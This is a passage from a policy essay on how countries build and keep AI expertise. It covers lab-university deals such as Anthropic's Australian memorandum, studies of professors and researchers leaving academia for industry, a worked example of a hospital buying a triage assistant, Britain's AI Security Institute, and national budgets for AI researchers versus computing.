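The memorandum states that it has no legal effect and commits neither side to anything further. It also gives Anthropic no advantage in government purchasing, which is a sensible protection. A Department of Industry, Science and Resources brief for its ministers compares the memorandum to a "head agreement", under which departments might later negotiate detailed deals. The brief also records that no government grant involved Anthropic. Australia therefore gave up very little for the memorandum, and whether it gains anything will depend on any such deals.

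#### What the A$3 million buys

Anthropic announced that it would give A$3 million (about US$2.1 million) in credits to four institutions: the Australian National University (ANU), Curtin University, the Garvan Institute of Medical Research and Murdoch Children's Research Institute. The credits made headlines, but they were announced separately and are not in the memorandum.

ANU's School of Computing gets A$500,000 for teaching. According to ANU, student project teams were already using Claude and its coding tool, and a large first-year course and a new course on building websites quickly would use them next. The school wants every student to have the same tools, whatever their income. These students will learn to write software with an AI agent, a skill employers want, but they will not learn how Anthropic trained the agent.

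The medical projects may do more for the country. A team at ANU is building tools that capture what specialists in rare diseases know, so that diagnosis depends less on whether the right specialist is available. Garvan and a partner want to automate the genetic analysis that delays diagnosis for children with rare conditions. Murdoch is looking for ways to treat childhood heart disease. The researchers on these projects will understand both a medical field and the mistakes language models make in it. Hospitals need people who know both, and work inside a frontier lab would not train them.

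However, a university cannot pay students or supervisors with credits. A$3 million in cash would support about twenty doctoral students for four years, assuming A$35,000 a year each. The credits presumably cost Anthropic less than their face value, and they introduce a few thousand future programmers to its product. If they run out before the university finds money to replace them, it will have to change the courses or pay for the product itself.

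### Britain's biosecurity lab and Nvidia's computing time

Britain is getting more from the companies and spending far more itself. In October 2026 the government promised £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will look for new biological threats and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The companies will add up to £200 million between them, none of it in cash (Stan, 2026, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*). OpenAI is giving £100 million in compute and model credits, as well as access to its models. Anthropic is giving up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support.

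The same month, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, pledged $250 million of computing power to British research on the safety of AI agents. *Nvidia’s $250m UK AI bet sparks warning over 'foreign dependence'* (Koopman, 2026) reports that the company will supply $50 million of computing power a year for five years to researchers at Oxford, University College London and Imperial College London.

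| | Anthropic in Australia | British biosecurity lab | Nvidia in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's contribution | A$3 million in credits | Up to £200 million in credits, compute, model access and support | $250 million in computing power |
| Who receives it | Four research institutions | A new non-profit organisation | Three universities |
| Public money announced with it | None | £100 million | None |
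| What people can practise | Building on a finished model | Applying advanced models to biology | Running large experiments, and possibly training models |

The £100 million of public money may matter more to British expertise than the companies' £200 million, because it can pay salaries. A biologist who spends five years at the lab will still know the work if OpenAI withdraws. Several public bodies will also take part. The medicines regulator plans to work with the lab on rules for drugs that AI has helped design, so some of the knowledge should reach officials. But the government had not named a director, a site or a start date, or said how many years the £100 million would cover.

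OpenAI's share includes access through its Rosalind Biodefense programme. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* offers "trusted developers" free use of GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-sciences research, and help with launching what they build. OpenAI presumably decides whom to trust, which is reasonable for a model that could also help someone make a weapon. But it means that OpenAI or the American government could end the lab's access as abruptly as Fable 5 disappeared in June.

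Nvidia's gift could teach students more about how models work than either company's credits. At $2.50 per chip-hour, $50 million a year would keep about 2,300 chips running continuously. Even divided among three universities, that would allow far larger projects than four chips per researcher. If the terms let students train their own models, Britain would gain some of the practical experience that a frontier lab's staff get. But the research is supposed to be about agents, and much of that can be done with existing models. All three universities are also among the country's strongest, so the gift will do little to spread expertise beyond the south-east of England.

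#### Dependence on the companies

Koopman quotes Indranil Bandyopadhyay, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, who worries about Nvidia's influence on what counts as safe. Researchers who work mainly with one company's tools may design tests that suit those tools. Bandyopadhyay wants the government to insist on open publication and to link the work to its own programme for evaluating AI.

This seems right, and the problem goes beyond test design. A group that relies on free computing will hesitate to publish something embarrassing about the supplier. If it does publish, readers may wonder what it left out. Public funding has its own pressures, but a government usually has less at stake in whether a particular company's product passes a test. A university can reduce the risk by taking help from several companies, declaring all of it, and above all keeping enough public money to finish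 a project if a company objects.

### When professors leave

Universities gain help from the labs but also lose staff to them. The most detailed study of what students lose is Gofman and Jin's *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2022), which covers a period before ChatGPT. They searched professional profiles and found 211 AI professors at North American universities who moved wholly or partly into industry between 2004 and 2018. Of these, 149 took jobs at companies and 62 founded their own. One moved in 2004, compared with 40 in 2018. By 2018, the professors who left accounted for almost 19% of the citations to AI research at their universities, up from about 5% in the years to 2011.

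Gofman and Jin then looked at 504 people who graduated from 84 universities between 2010 and 2018 and went on to found AI start-ups. For each university and year, they calculated the share of AI professors who had left, averaged over the six years before the students graduated. Their main equation is, in simplified form,

ln(1 + *E*) = *u* + *y* + *βD* + *γR*

where *E* is the number of graduates who later founded an AI start-up, *D* is the average yearly share of AI professors who left, and *R* is the rank of the university's computer science department. The term *u* allows for lasting differences between universities, and *y* for changes that affect all of them in a given year. When *D* counts only professors with tenure (a permanent post), *β* is about −2.6. A typical rise in *D* of two percentage points therefore goes with about 5% fewer founders. For a department with seven AI professors,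 the average in the study, that is slightly less than losing one of them in six years.

The founders' start-ups also raised about 20% less in their early funding rounds, or $1.66 million less on average, when departures of tenured faculty four to six years before the founders' graduation rose by a typical amount.

#### Whether the departures were the cause

Gofman and Jin think that students founded fewer companies because they learned less about AI. Professors' departures mattered most when they happened four to six years before graduation, so many of the students arrived too late to meet the professor. The effect was strongest for professors who specialized in deep learning, the kind of AI behind today's language models, and for those at top universities. It was clear for students with master's degrees and doctorates, but not for undergraduates. Departures had no measurable effect on other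 software start-ups from the same universities, so a general decline in the university or its city is an unlikely explanation. Universities that lost professors did not attract fewer doctoral students with prestigious fellowships either.

Some doubt remains because a university whose AI group was already getting weaker might both lose professors and produce fewer AI founders for that reason. A comparison with other software start-ups would not reveal this, and the department's overall rank is only a rough check. Gofman and Jin (2024) published the final version in the *Journal of Finance* with the same main conclusion.

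The effect on company formation is also small in absolute terms. The average university in the study produced two AI founders every three years, so a 5% drop would mean one fewer founder about every 30 years. Strictly, the equation applies the 5% to one plus the number of founders, which would mean one fewer every 12 years. 87% of the founders set up in a different city from their university, so the university's region would usually not have gained the company anyway. The study is more worrying as a sign that students learned less, because that also affects the students who never found a company, who are the majority.

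Universities can apparently prevent much of the damage. *The AI brain drain* (Gofman, 2021) reports further results from an earlier, smaller version of the data. When a university replaced a professor with someone of similar standing, the departure had no measurable effect on students' start-ups. When it hired someone without tenure or from a lower-ranked university, the harm was worse than usual. Few universities can find an equally good replacement quickly, and those that succeed have probably taken that person from another university.

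### When younger researchers leave

Professors are a small part of the movement of AI researchers from universities to industry. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need* summarises a study of 42,000 AI researchers in American census and publication records. The share who worked in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Young researchers who joined large, long-established companies drove the growth in moves from universities. Pay is an obvious reason. In industry, "top 1% earnings" (which could mean the threshold or the average) rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2019, after inflation, while top academic salaries rose from $301,000 to $392,000.

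Researchers who left academia for good earned 63% more than similar people who changed jobs within it. They wrote 65% fewer papers a year, a slightly steeper fall than Miserocchi and colleagues found. They also filed 530% more patents, but they must have started from almost none, since the chance of patenting at all rose by only six percentage points.

Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, found a growing net flow of AI researchers from universities to industry. Those most likely to move worked on deep learning and had many citations. Other researchers cited their work more at first after they moved, but this advantage faded the longer they stayed in industry. A few researchers moved from companies to universities.

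*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), by the same group with new co-authors, reports that researchers' work tends to become less novel and less influential after they move to industry. Schneier and Sanders quote an estimate from the paper, based on a model of nearly seven million papers, that a highly cited researcher about five years into a career was 100 times as likely to move to industry in the following year as a ten-year veteran with average citations. Because the estimate compares two extremes, it helps show which researchers leave but is a poor guide to how many do.

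The studies disagree about quality, since Miserocchi and colleagues found a rise in high-impact papers. This may be because they cover different companies and years, or measure influence differently. A company may also keep its best ideas secret, which would make its staff's published work look worse than their actual work. The fall in the number of papers probably matters more for a country's universities than either finding about quality, because students and rival researchers can only learn from work they can read.

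### Who will be able to judge the labs

In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Lawfare, 2026), Bharat Chandar of Stanford and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas argue that society may lose the expertise it needs to govern AI as the labs hire professors and students. Lab staff use models that are months ahead of what the public can get. Chandar and Frazier note that AI agents at OpenAI do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day the median researcher works. People outside the labs have to guess what such systems can do, and their guesses quickly go out of date.

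When academics join frontier labs, countries lose independent experts. A parliament drafting a law on AI, a court, or a ministry choosing between two bids needs experts who understand the technology and don't work for the companies affected. Former academics can still give evidence after they join a lab, and they will often be better informed, but they can no longer speak freely against their employer. A large country may have enough experts left. A small one may have only five people who can explain how a frontier model works, and losing two of them to labs would seriously reduce the independent advice it can get.

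Chandar and Frazier's argument is strongest for knowledge of the latest models, which is also the hardest kind to keep in a university. A professor who turns down a lab's offer stays independent but does not get to see the unreleased model. Solving the problem therefore takes more than keeping researchers out of the labs, because some of them also need access as outsiders, with a public salary and the right to report what they find.

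### What universities get back

The usual compromise is a shared appointment, in which the professor works part of the week at a lab and still teaches, and the university keeps a famous professor it could not otherwise afford. But Gofman found that students did worse after a professor went part time than after one left altogether. Part-time professors had less attention for their students, and because they still held their posts, the university could not hire full-time successors. The comparison is not quite fair, since the most prominent professors are the most likely to keep a university post, and students would have lost more from their absence in any case. Still, it suggests that universities need a replacement teacher as much when a professor takes a shared appointment as when one resigns.

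Researchers can also bring industry experience back to universities. Neil Lawrence left the University of Sheffield to lead machine learning at Amazon's Cambridge office, and in 2019 became Cambridge University's first DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning. His students can learn how a large company uses AI from someone who has done it, though DeepMind paid for the chair. Such returns will stay rare while the pay gap is so large. Universities make them rarer when they judge applicants by recent papers, because a good engineer who has spent four years at a frontier lab may have published nothing. They could count a successful training run or widely used software instead.

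Better job prospects for students may be the largest benefit. Students who expect to earn well in AI will choose to study it, and many will end up at a bank or hospital instead of a lab. There is little direct evidence of how many extra students the labs attract. The country also benefits only if the graduates stay, which is more likely in London than in Lisbon. Extra students are also of little use if the people who should teach them have left the universities.

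Schneier and Sanders think universities should stop trying to match the labs' pay for stars. They would raise stipends for doctoral students and salaries for postdoctoral researchers, and limit pay growth for well-known professors. This would probably make it harder to keep a few famous people. But the census study and the work of Jurowetzki and colleagues both show that younger researchers are the most likely to leave, and a modest raise matters more to someone on a stipend than to a professor with a million-dollar offer. Schneier and Sanders also want universities to reward people who advise governments or maintain free software, which would help keep the independent experts whom Chandar and Frazier fear losing.

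### Terms that leave expertise in the country

Governments and universities can write better agreements than most of those they have signed so far. These terms would help:

- **Money for people.** For every pound of credits, someone should provide cash for doctoral students, engineers and supervisors. The British biosecurity lab has this, and Australia's credits do not.
- **Computing that students control.** They should be able to start, break and repair their own training runs, even small ones.
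- **A deadline for company checks.** The lab might have 30 days to remove trade secrets and personal data from a draft. After that the university may publish, including results that the lab dislikes.
- **Long placements with a job to return to.** Six months is a reasonable minimum. Sending two or three people from the same department gives them someone to talk to when they get back.
- **A full replacement for any professor who goes part time.** The lab can pay, since it is getting the professor.
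- **A second supplier.** Staff should test their systems on at least one other model, preferably an open one, before they rely on them in a hospital or ministry.
- **A public record of results.** The university should report where former interns, fellows and students work after two years and after five.

Of these terms, the replacement professor has the best evidence, from Gofman's comparison. Support for the others comes more from how people learn than from any trial of university partnerships, and nobody has yet compared one set of terms with another.

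A lab may refuse some of these conditions, especially control over its own chips and freedom to publish about its models. But most of the terms cost very little compared with what labs already spend on recruitment, and a lab that wants to hire a university's graduates has an interest in the university keeping enough researchers to teach them. Australia has an early opportunity to seek such terms. If its departments negotiate detailed agreements under the memorandum, they could start by asking Anthropic how many hours of computing "access to its infrastructure" in clause 5.2 means.

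## How expertise affects the way a country deploys AI

Governments want interns, returnees and visiting engineers mainly so that hospitals, companies and ministries will use AI better. An organisation deploys AI well if it uses AI where AI helps, chooses a system that suits the work, catches the system's mistakes before they do much harm, and can change supplier without interrupting its work. Surveys that count AI users don't measure most of this, because a hospital whose staff all use a chatbot badly still counts as an adopter.

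### A triage assistant, from purchase to monitoring

A hospital might use a language model in its emergency department. A nurse would type notes about each new patient, the model would suggest how urgent the case is, and the nurse would decide.

Somebody should first check that slow triage is what keeps patients waiting. If the wards are full, faster triage only moves patients from one queue to another, and a supplier has little reason to point this out. Health services have made this kind of mistake on a large scale. The economists Garicano and Saa-Requejo note in *Three theses on AI value capture* that the United States spent $27 billion from 2009 on computerizing hospital records. More than a decade later, doctors were spending about half their day completing those records and a quarter with patients.

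Next the hospital compares bids. Suppose a supplier reports that its product catches 90% of urgent cases and that 90% of its warnings are right. The supplier tested it on 1,000 old cases, half of them urgent, and got 450 correct warnings and 50 false ones. But at this hospital only 50 in every 1,000 patients are urgent. The same product will catch 45 of them and raise 95 false alarms, so about two in three warnings will be wrong. A buyer who doesn't see this will sign the contract, and within a month the nurses will be ignoring the warnings.

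An expert buyer would insist on a silent trial, in which the software rates real patients for some weeks but the nurses don't see the ratings. Testing software on a hospital's own patients can reveal serious flaws in the supplier's product. Wong and colleagues (2021) examined a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals were using. At the University of Michigan's hospital, it missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Michigan had researchers who could find this out, but many of the other hospitals presumably did not.

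Installing an AI model in a hospital introduces faults that the supplier's test scores don't reflect. If the records system leaves the blood pressure field empty, the model may classify the patient as healthy. An engineer would test what happens when data are missing, decide which patient details may leave the hospital, and make sure the department can work manually when the connection fails. The supplier's engineers can do most of this, but they usually know less about the hospital's old software than its own staff do.

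Once the assistant is running, nurses may come to trust it too much. The hospital can detect this by asking them to write down their own ratings for a random sample of patients before they see the assistant's. Otherwise, growing agreement between the nurses and the assistant looks like success even if the nurses have stopped checking its ratings.

Suppliers also update their models, so a careful hospital keeps a set of past cases that senior doctors have rated and tests the assistant on them again after every update. Choosing the cases takes some skill. A random 500 would include only about 25 urgent ones. If an update doubled the share of urgent cases that the assistant missed, from 10% to 20%, the number missed would rise from two or three to about five, which could easily be chance. With 300 urgent cases, the number would rise from about 30 to about 60, which is very unlikely to be chance.

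The same test cases make it possible to change supplier. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht warns that an exporter of AI may raise prices, ration supply when computing power is short, or cut off the importing country. To guard against price rises, he recommends building the surrounding software so that one model can replace another. Garicano and Saa-Requejo call changing providers a configuration change, which is true of the software, but the hospital still has to know whether the replacement is safe. Without its own test cases, it would have to repeat the whole evaluation while patients waited. Customers had no time for such an evaluation when Fable 5 became unavailable in June 2026.

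Falling back on an open model may mean a smaller drop in quality than it once did. Britain's AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on cyber-security tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A hospital would need to run its own comparison for triage, because how well a model finds software flaws is a poor guide to how well it reads a nurse's notes.

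| Task | Who can do it | How much frontier-lab experience would help |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether triage is the bottleneck | A doctor or manager who knows the department | Hardly at all |
| Comparing bids | A statistician and an informed buyer | Somewhat, in spotting flattering tests |
| Connecting the assistant to hospital records | A software engineer | A little |
| Testing and monitoring it | A clinician with data skills, or a doctor and an analyst together | A good deal, for faults peculiar to language models |
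| Changing supplier | The engineer and the testers, with a lawyer for the contract | Somewhat |

### Ding's case for ordinary engineers

Most of the people in that table have never worked at a frontier lab and don't need to. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes a similar argument about whole countries in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He says that great powers have gained most from general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which keep improving and have uses in most industries. He thinks the country that spreads such a technology fastest gains the most, and that doing so depends on a broad base of engineers with the relevant skills. According to the theory he opposes, the advantage goes to whichever country leads a new industry and keeps its profits.

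Ding draws his evidence from past industrial revolutions in Stanford HAI's *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race* (2022). Britain found a cheap way to make wrought iron in the late 1700s, but exports of iron goods earned it little. The main effect on growth came after about 1815, once engineers were using the iron to build machinery for other industries. Later in the 1800s, Britain, France and Germany were ahead of the United States in science and made very sophisticated machine tools. But American firms used such tools across more industries, and the United States overtook all three countries.

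Ding credits American education for much of this. The Morrill Act of 1862 funded universities that taught practical subjects, and many of them set up engineering courses. Britain trained too few mechanical engineers, while Germany trained plenty but benefited less from them because their education was mostly theoretical and their links to industry were weak. The German case suggests that the number of graduates alone is a poor measure of a government's AI policy.

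Japan is a more recent example. It led the world in consumer electronics in the 1980s, and according to the leading-industry theory it should have overtaken the United States. Ding argues that it failed to because computers spread more widely through the American economy. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is a set of reviews with a reply from Ding. In it, David Kang objects that Japan had about half as many people as the United States and was never likely to catch up. Ding answers that Japan did pose a real challenge, since its income per head reached about 85% of the American level and its total output 71%.

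Daniel Drezner objects in the same reviews that nobody can tell in advance which technologies will prove general-purpose, and that the benefits arrive too late to interest politicians. The first objection is now weaker for AI, since doctors, lawyers and programmers already use the same models. The second is harder to answer, since Ding suggested in 2022 that AI might take four decades to show up in national productivity. Ding also argues that leaders can at least avoid harm, for example by not shutting out the Chinese students who add to America's supply of AI engineers.

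Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI might break the pattern because it replaces workers. Unlike a steam engine, which could not train mechanics, a language model can teach programming, write software and help test it. A country may therefore need fewer engineers to spread AI than it needed to spread electricity. So far, this has not made deployment quick. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite Stanford's 2026 AI Index, in which the use of AI agents was still below 10% in nearly all business functions.

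### The case for frontier researchers

Leicht has argued the opposite, that leading AI development may bring a lasting advantage. In an interview with Reed for 80,000 Hours, he explained that if a country's firms get better models a few months early, they can improve their products, learn from the results, and start the next round sooner. A small lead grows if factories and laboratories respond quickly enough, but a few months hardly matter if a new product takes two years to reach production anyway. In *The AI Divide*, Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026) warn that competition between the United States and China could leave most countries behind.

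A government that expects a small lead to grow will want its own frontier model and the researchers to train it. Leicht estimates that a group of allied democracies would need about $500 billion over four years and around three million advanced chips, most likely with American permission. He doubts that any treasury would agree to the spending. He adds that researchers hired away from American labs would work much more slowly without American coding agents, which already do a large part of the labs' work.

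For most countries, the two theories lead to much the same policy. However important frontier models are, a government that can't pay for the chips can't build one, even with fifty frontier researchers. It can still employ those researchers to test imported models, advise ministers and teach, all of which helps deployment.

In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) accept this limit and build a strategy around it. Leicht and Ball, who has advised the White House on AI, argue that middle powers, meaning countries with strong institutions and industry but no frontier AI, can compete and even lead in adapting AI to their governments and economies, without spending money on a race to build frontier AI that they would lose. In the summary published by the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, they ask governments to decide how they will secure access to imported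 models, reform public services, keep a valuable part of the AI economy, and support citizens if income shifts from wages to profits earned abroad.

In Ding's account, countries fail when they train too few engineers or leave them isolated from industry. A country following Leicht and Ball's strategy could train enough engineers and still fail because an exporter withholds the models or officials avoid difficult reforms. In *Bureaucracy and the Future of Global AI Competition*, McBride (2025) likewise complains that discussions of AI rivalry focus on compute, energy, talent and capital and often neglect bureaucracy.

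Garicano and Saa-Requejo doubt that most organisations are held back by the quality of their models. Suppose a tax authority uses AI to look for fraud. Existing models can compare declarations and find odd ones, but the authority must justify every decision against a taxpayer in law and defend it on appeal. More lawyers or a better appeals procedure would help it more than a newer model would. If this is typical, the most serious shortage in AI deployment may be of managers with the authority to change how people work, which visa schemes for machine-learning researchers will not fix.

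### What the adoption figures can show

Firms with more technical skills tend to use AI more. In an OECD study of firms in 11 countries, Calvino and Fontanelli (2023) found that those using AI were more productive, especially the large ones. AI users also had more IT skills, faster internet connections and more of other digital technologies, which seemed to explain much of their productivity advantage. Skills may help firms use AI, but the same pattern would appear if good managers hired skilled people, bought AI and ran productive firms for unrelated reasons.

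Ding tested his theory beyond the great powers by comparing software-engineering education with the spread of computers across a larger group of countries. The comparison has a similar weakness, since a country that can afford good computing courses can also afford computers. Demand for programmers may also drive the education, because students choose computing where firms are already hiring. The test also covers computers rather than language models, which are much easier to use without training.

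*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) estimates the causal effect of an AI assistant on the productivity of about 5,000 customer-support staff. Some staff got the assistant months before others, so the researchers could compare the two groups over the same period. The assistant raised the number of problems staff solved per hour by about 15% on average. The least experienced staff gained most, and the most experienced gained little.

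Staff with little training did well with the assistant, which is evidence against the idea that everyone who uses AI needs special skills. The result is weaker evidence about the skills needed to build and introduce such a system. A software company had built the assistant from records of past conversations, so it was fitted to the staff's work, and the employer had chosen to introduce it gradually.

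Countries can use a lot of AI without having many elite researchers. Microsoft estimated that 64% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates were using generative AI at the end of 2025, and 46% in Norway, compared with 28% in the United States. The Emirates and Norway each have at most a tiny share of the world's leading AI researchers, while the United States has about a third of the authors in the Carnegie count. Good internet connections, high incomes and enthusiastic governments probably explain more of the ranking than talent does. However, Microsoft's figures measure only how many people used the products, so they can't be used to compare how carefully Emirati and American hospitals test their triage software.

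A government could test whether experts improve AI deployment with an experiment. It might set up a team of AI specialists for hospitals, choose by lottery which ones get help in the first year, and compare the two groups on dangerous errors, waiting times and the cost of contracts. The lottery would add almost no burden, since the team couldn't start everywhere at once anyway. Until someone does this, the case for expertise rests mainly on knowledge of how deployments fail.

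### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government has gone further than most in hiring people who understand frontier models. In November 2023 it set up the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, within its science and technology department. The institute employs about 200 people, according to a job advertisement for its director. More than 100 are technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The director runs policy, national security and operations, and shares the leadership equally with a chief research officer.

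The institute pays well by civil service standards but much less than the AI industry. Most offers for one recent technical post fell between £65,000 and £145,000, plus a generous pension contribution. The salary includes a "technical talent allowance" for specialists on top of base pay. The top of that range is less than a quarter of the £630,000 that Anthropic has advertised in London. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, judge that the institute has nonetheless brought top technical people into government. Early access to models, plenty of computing power and work that affects national policy evidently make up for some of the difference in pay.

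Security rules limit whom the British government can hire for AI work. According to the AI Security Institute's careers page, the usual levels of vetting require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest level normally requires ten. Not every post needs vetting, but a researcher who has just arrived on a Global Talent visa may have to wait before taking some of the most sensitive jobs, while a nearby frontier lab could hire the same person immediately.

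#### What the government has gained

The AI Security Institute's tests have found dozens of weaknesses in frontier models before release. That number comes from its parent department, which has an interest in a good result, but the labs keep sending it models, which suggests that the findings are useful. The institute's testing software, Inspect, is free for anyone to use, and several other national institutes have adopted it. At the end of 2025 the institute published its first report on trends in frontier AI, based on two years of tests. A minister who wants to know how quickly models are improving at cyber attacks can therefore ask people who have measured it instead of relying on the companies' announcements.

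Staff at the UK's AI Security Institute have also moved closer to the centre of government. In September 2026 the government made Jade Leung the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to its AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). In such roles, an official with first-hand knowledge of models can influence decisions well outside one research body.

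The benefits for ordinary deployment are less obvious. A hospital comparing triage assistants needs to know whether the product works on its patients, whereas the institute studies whether models could help someone make a weapon or attack a network. Cavanaugh and Camilleri advise against putting the institute in charge of AI in public services, because this would overstretch its technical staff. They would rather it help set standards for independent testing firms, which Britain's accreditation service could certify, giving public bodies a list of competent testers to hire. This would spread scarce expertise efficiently, although the government would have to widen the institute's remit first.

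#### Seventeen days without assured access

The institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from the institute. The aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). News of the request came the day after Leung's appointment.

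Seventeen days later the United States reversed its position. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a Telegraph report that American developers could again share models with the institute before release. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) that he was "very confident" of being able to test the latest models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

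The institute's expertise had not changed during those weeks. It gave Narayan something to offer when he lobbied Washington, but the institute could not overrule a request from the labs' own government. It is also unclear whether this expertise won back the access, since Narayan credited an AI summit that King Charles had hosted. A British law requiring tests before a model went on sale in Britain would at least bind the companies, but it could not force the United States to allow the tests, and British customers might get the models later.

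Even without early access, the institute could test models on the day of their release, and it could test open models, which no foreign official can withdraw. A hospital doesn't need a model months before everyone else, so most of the expertise useful for deployment would survive a longer interruption. But the British government would lose the warning time it needs to repair its own systems before attackers get the same tools.

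### Whether suppliers make local experts unnecessary

A hospital probably doesn't need in-house AI specialists for low-risk work such as drafting appointment letters, and a small clinic would waste money hiring one for that. The latest models can write a test plan, check the statistics in a bid and explain both to someone who has never studied the subject. OpenAI's forward-deployed engineers know the company's products better than a hospital's staff ever will, and may already have adapted them for a dozen other hospitals.

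The argument is weaker where errors are dangerous or the contract is large, because the supplier has an interest in what it advises. Its engineers can tell the hospital how to use the product, but they are unlikely to recommend a cheaper rival or say that the hospital should first open another ward. They may also choose tests that their product passes. This can happen without dishonesty, because an engineer who works on one company's models all year will naturally think of solutions that use them.

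Asking a rival company's model to check the work removes some of this bias. It would probably have caught the misleading 90% in the triage bid if someone had thought to ask how many of the test cases were urgent. But models trained on similar material can make the same mistakes, and neither will be answerable to a patient's family. Somebody at the hospital has to decide how many missed emergencies are acceptable in return for fewer false alarms, and needs to understand the evidence well enough to overrule both suppliers.

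Hospitals could share a specialist team for this work. If a country with 200 hospitals put three specialists in each, it would need 600, and many would have nothing to evaluate for much of the year. A national team of 30 could design the silent trials, maintain the test cases and compare suppliers. Each hospital would still need one or two people who understood the team's results and knew the local wards, because outside advice is of little use to an organisation without the expertise to understand and apply it. At the top of the pay range for that post at the AI Security Institute, the 30 specialists would cost £4.35 million a year before pensions, or less than £22,000 per hospital.

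## Why governments may invest too little in AI talent

Thirty specialists might be able to help 200 hospitals use AI safely for £4.35 million a year, yet few governments employ them. Governments may be spending too little on skilled people, or the specialists may be worth less in practice than they appear.

A country underfunds AI talent only if extra money would produce more skilled people, not just raise their pay, and enough of them would stay or come back. Something must also be keeping firms, students and ministers from paying for training that would be worth the money. Even then, the country might gain more by spending its next dollar on chips.

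### What the budgets show

Canada has the clearest figures, and they don't fit the idea that governments neglect people. Its 2025 budget promised C$1.7 billion over 12 years (Government of Canada, 2025) to recruit more than 1,000 researchers from abroad, including Canadian emigrants. Lowey (2025), in *Budget 2025 aims to “catalyze” private sector investment*, puts the first five years at C$879 million. The same budget gave public AI computing C$925.6 million over five years, but Signal49's *The Future is Now* points out that C$800 million of this was money from 2024, so only C$125.6 million was new. Over five years, Canada therefore promised seven times as much new money for recruiting researchers as for public AI computing.

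AI will get only part of the recruitment money. The scheme covers eight broad fields, from clean technology to food security, and one of them combines AI with quantum computing and cyber security. If that field received an eighth of the total, it would get about C$110 million over five years. Government of Canada (2026) announced the first 64 research chairs in August, at a cost of C$504 million over eight years. The three research areas it mentions are Arctic governance, medical imaging and sustainable transport.

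Canada's compute budget looks bigger than it is because the 2025 figure includes money announced earlier. The Dais, a policy institute in Toronto, found that almost 90% of the direct AI funding in the 2025 budget was not new. A Canadian senator described C$2 billion for compute in 2024 "followed by another $1 billion" in 2025. But C$800 million of the 2025 amount came out of the original C$2 billion (MobileSyrup, 2025), so the two budgets together provided about C$2.1 billion.

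The same thing happened in 2026. In June the country's industry department, ISED, published *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which promised C$700 million more to help smaller companies pay for computing. The minister announced the increase again on 26 November. *Canada Pours Another $700 Million Into AI Compute* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the fund will cover up to 80% of a company's cloud costs if the provider is Canadian. *Amii gets share of federal funding in AI strategy* (Swensrude, 2026) puts the whole strategy at C$2.3 billion, including about 70 more posts for AI researchers. The strategy gives no cost for those posts. At C$4 million each, the smaller of the two awards in the recruitment scheme, they would cost about C$280 million, or about 40% of the increase for computing.

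Other governments publish less comparable figures:

| | For researchers | For public computing |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, five years from 2025 | C$879 million, many fields | C$925.6 million, of which C$125.6 million is new |
| Britain, about five years from 2025 | £54 million, many fields | Up to £2 billion |
| European Union | €500 million for 2025–27, all fields | More than €20 billion over several years |
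| Singapore, five years from 2024 | Part of a fund of more than S$1 billion | Part of the same fund |

The British computing figure comes from *The State of AI in Canada* (Cohen, 2026). It includes a supercomputer in Edinburgh that the government shelved in 2024 and later revived, so some of this money is old too. The European computing figure is an estimate by Abecassis and colleagues, and much of it is for very large data centres that private investors are supposed to help fund. Singapore's budget combined compute, talent and industrial development in one sum. The table leaves out what Britain and the EU spend on doctoral students and university salaries through their ordinary research budgets.

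On these figures, Britain and the EU are spending about forty times as much on computing as on their main schemes to attract researchers. This doesn't show that talent is underfunded, because chips are expensive and a public supercomputer serves thousands of researchers whose salaries somebody else already pays. Even for a group of allied countries building a frontier model and paying its staff, Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, estimates $275–300 billion for compute and about $65 billion for staff, a ratio of a little over four to one. Whether talent is underfunded depends on what an additional researcher would achieve, which can't be read from budgets.

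### Why employers hesitate to train people

The economist Gary Becker gave the classic explanation in *Human Capital* (1964). Suppose a bank spends $100,000 teaching a programmer to test language models, and this raises the programmer's value to any employer from $150,000 to $200,000 a year. Rival banks will then offer close to $200,000. The first bank has to match the offer or lose the programmer, and either way it doesn't recover the cost of the training.

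The programmer gains $50,000 a year from the course, so has good reason to pay for it, either directly or by accepting lower pay while learning. Becker therefore did not conclude that too few people would be trained. But too few people train when they can't borrow the money or can't tell a good course from a bad one. A programmer could pay for an ordinary course in either of these ways, but hardly for a month's practice on several hundred chips.

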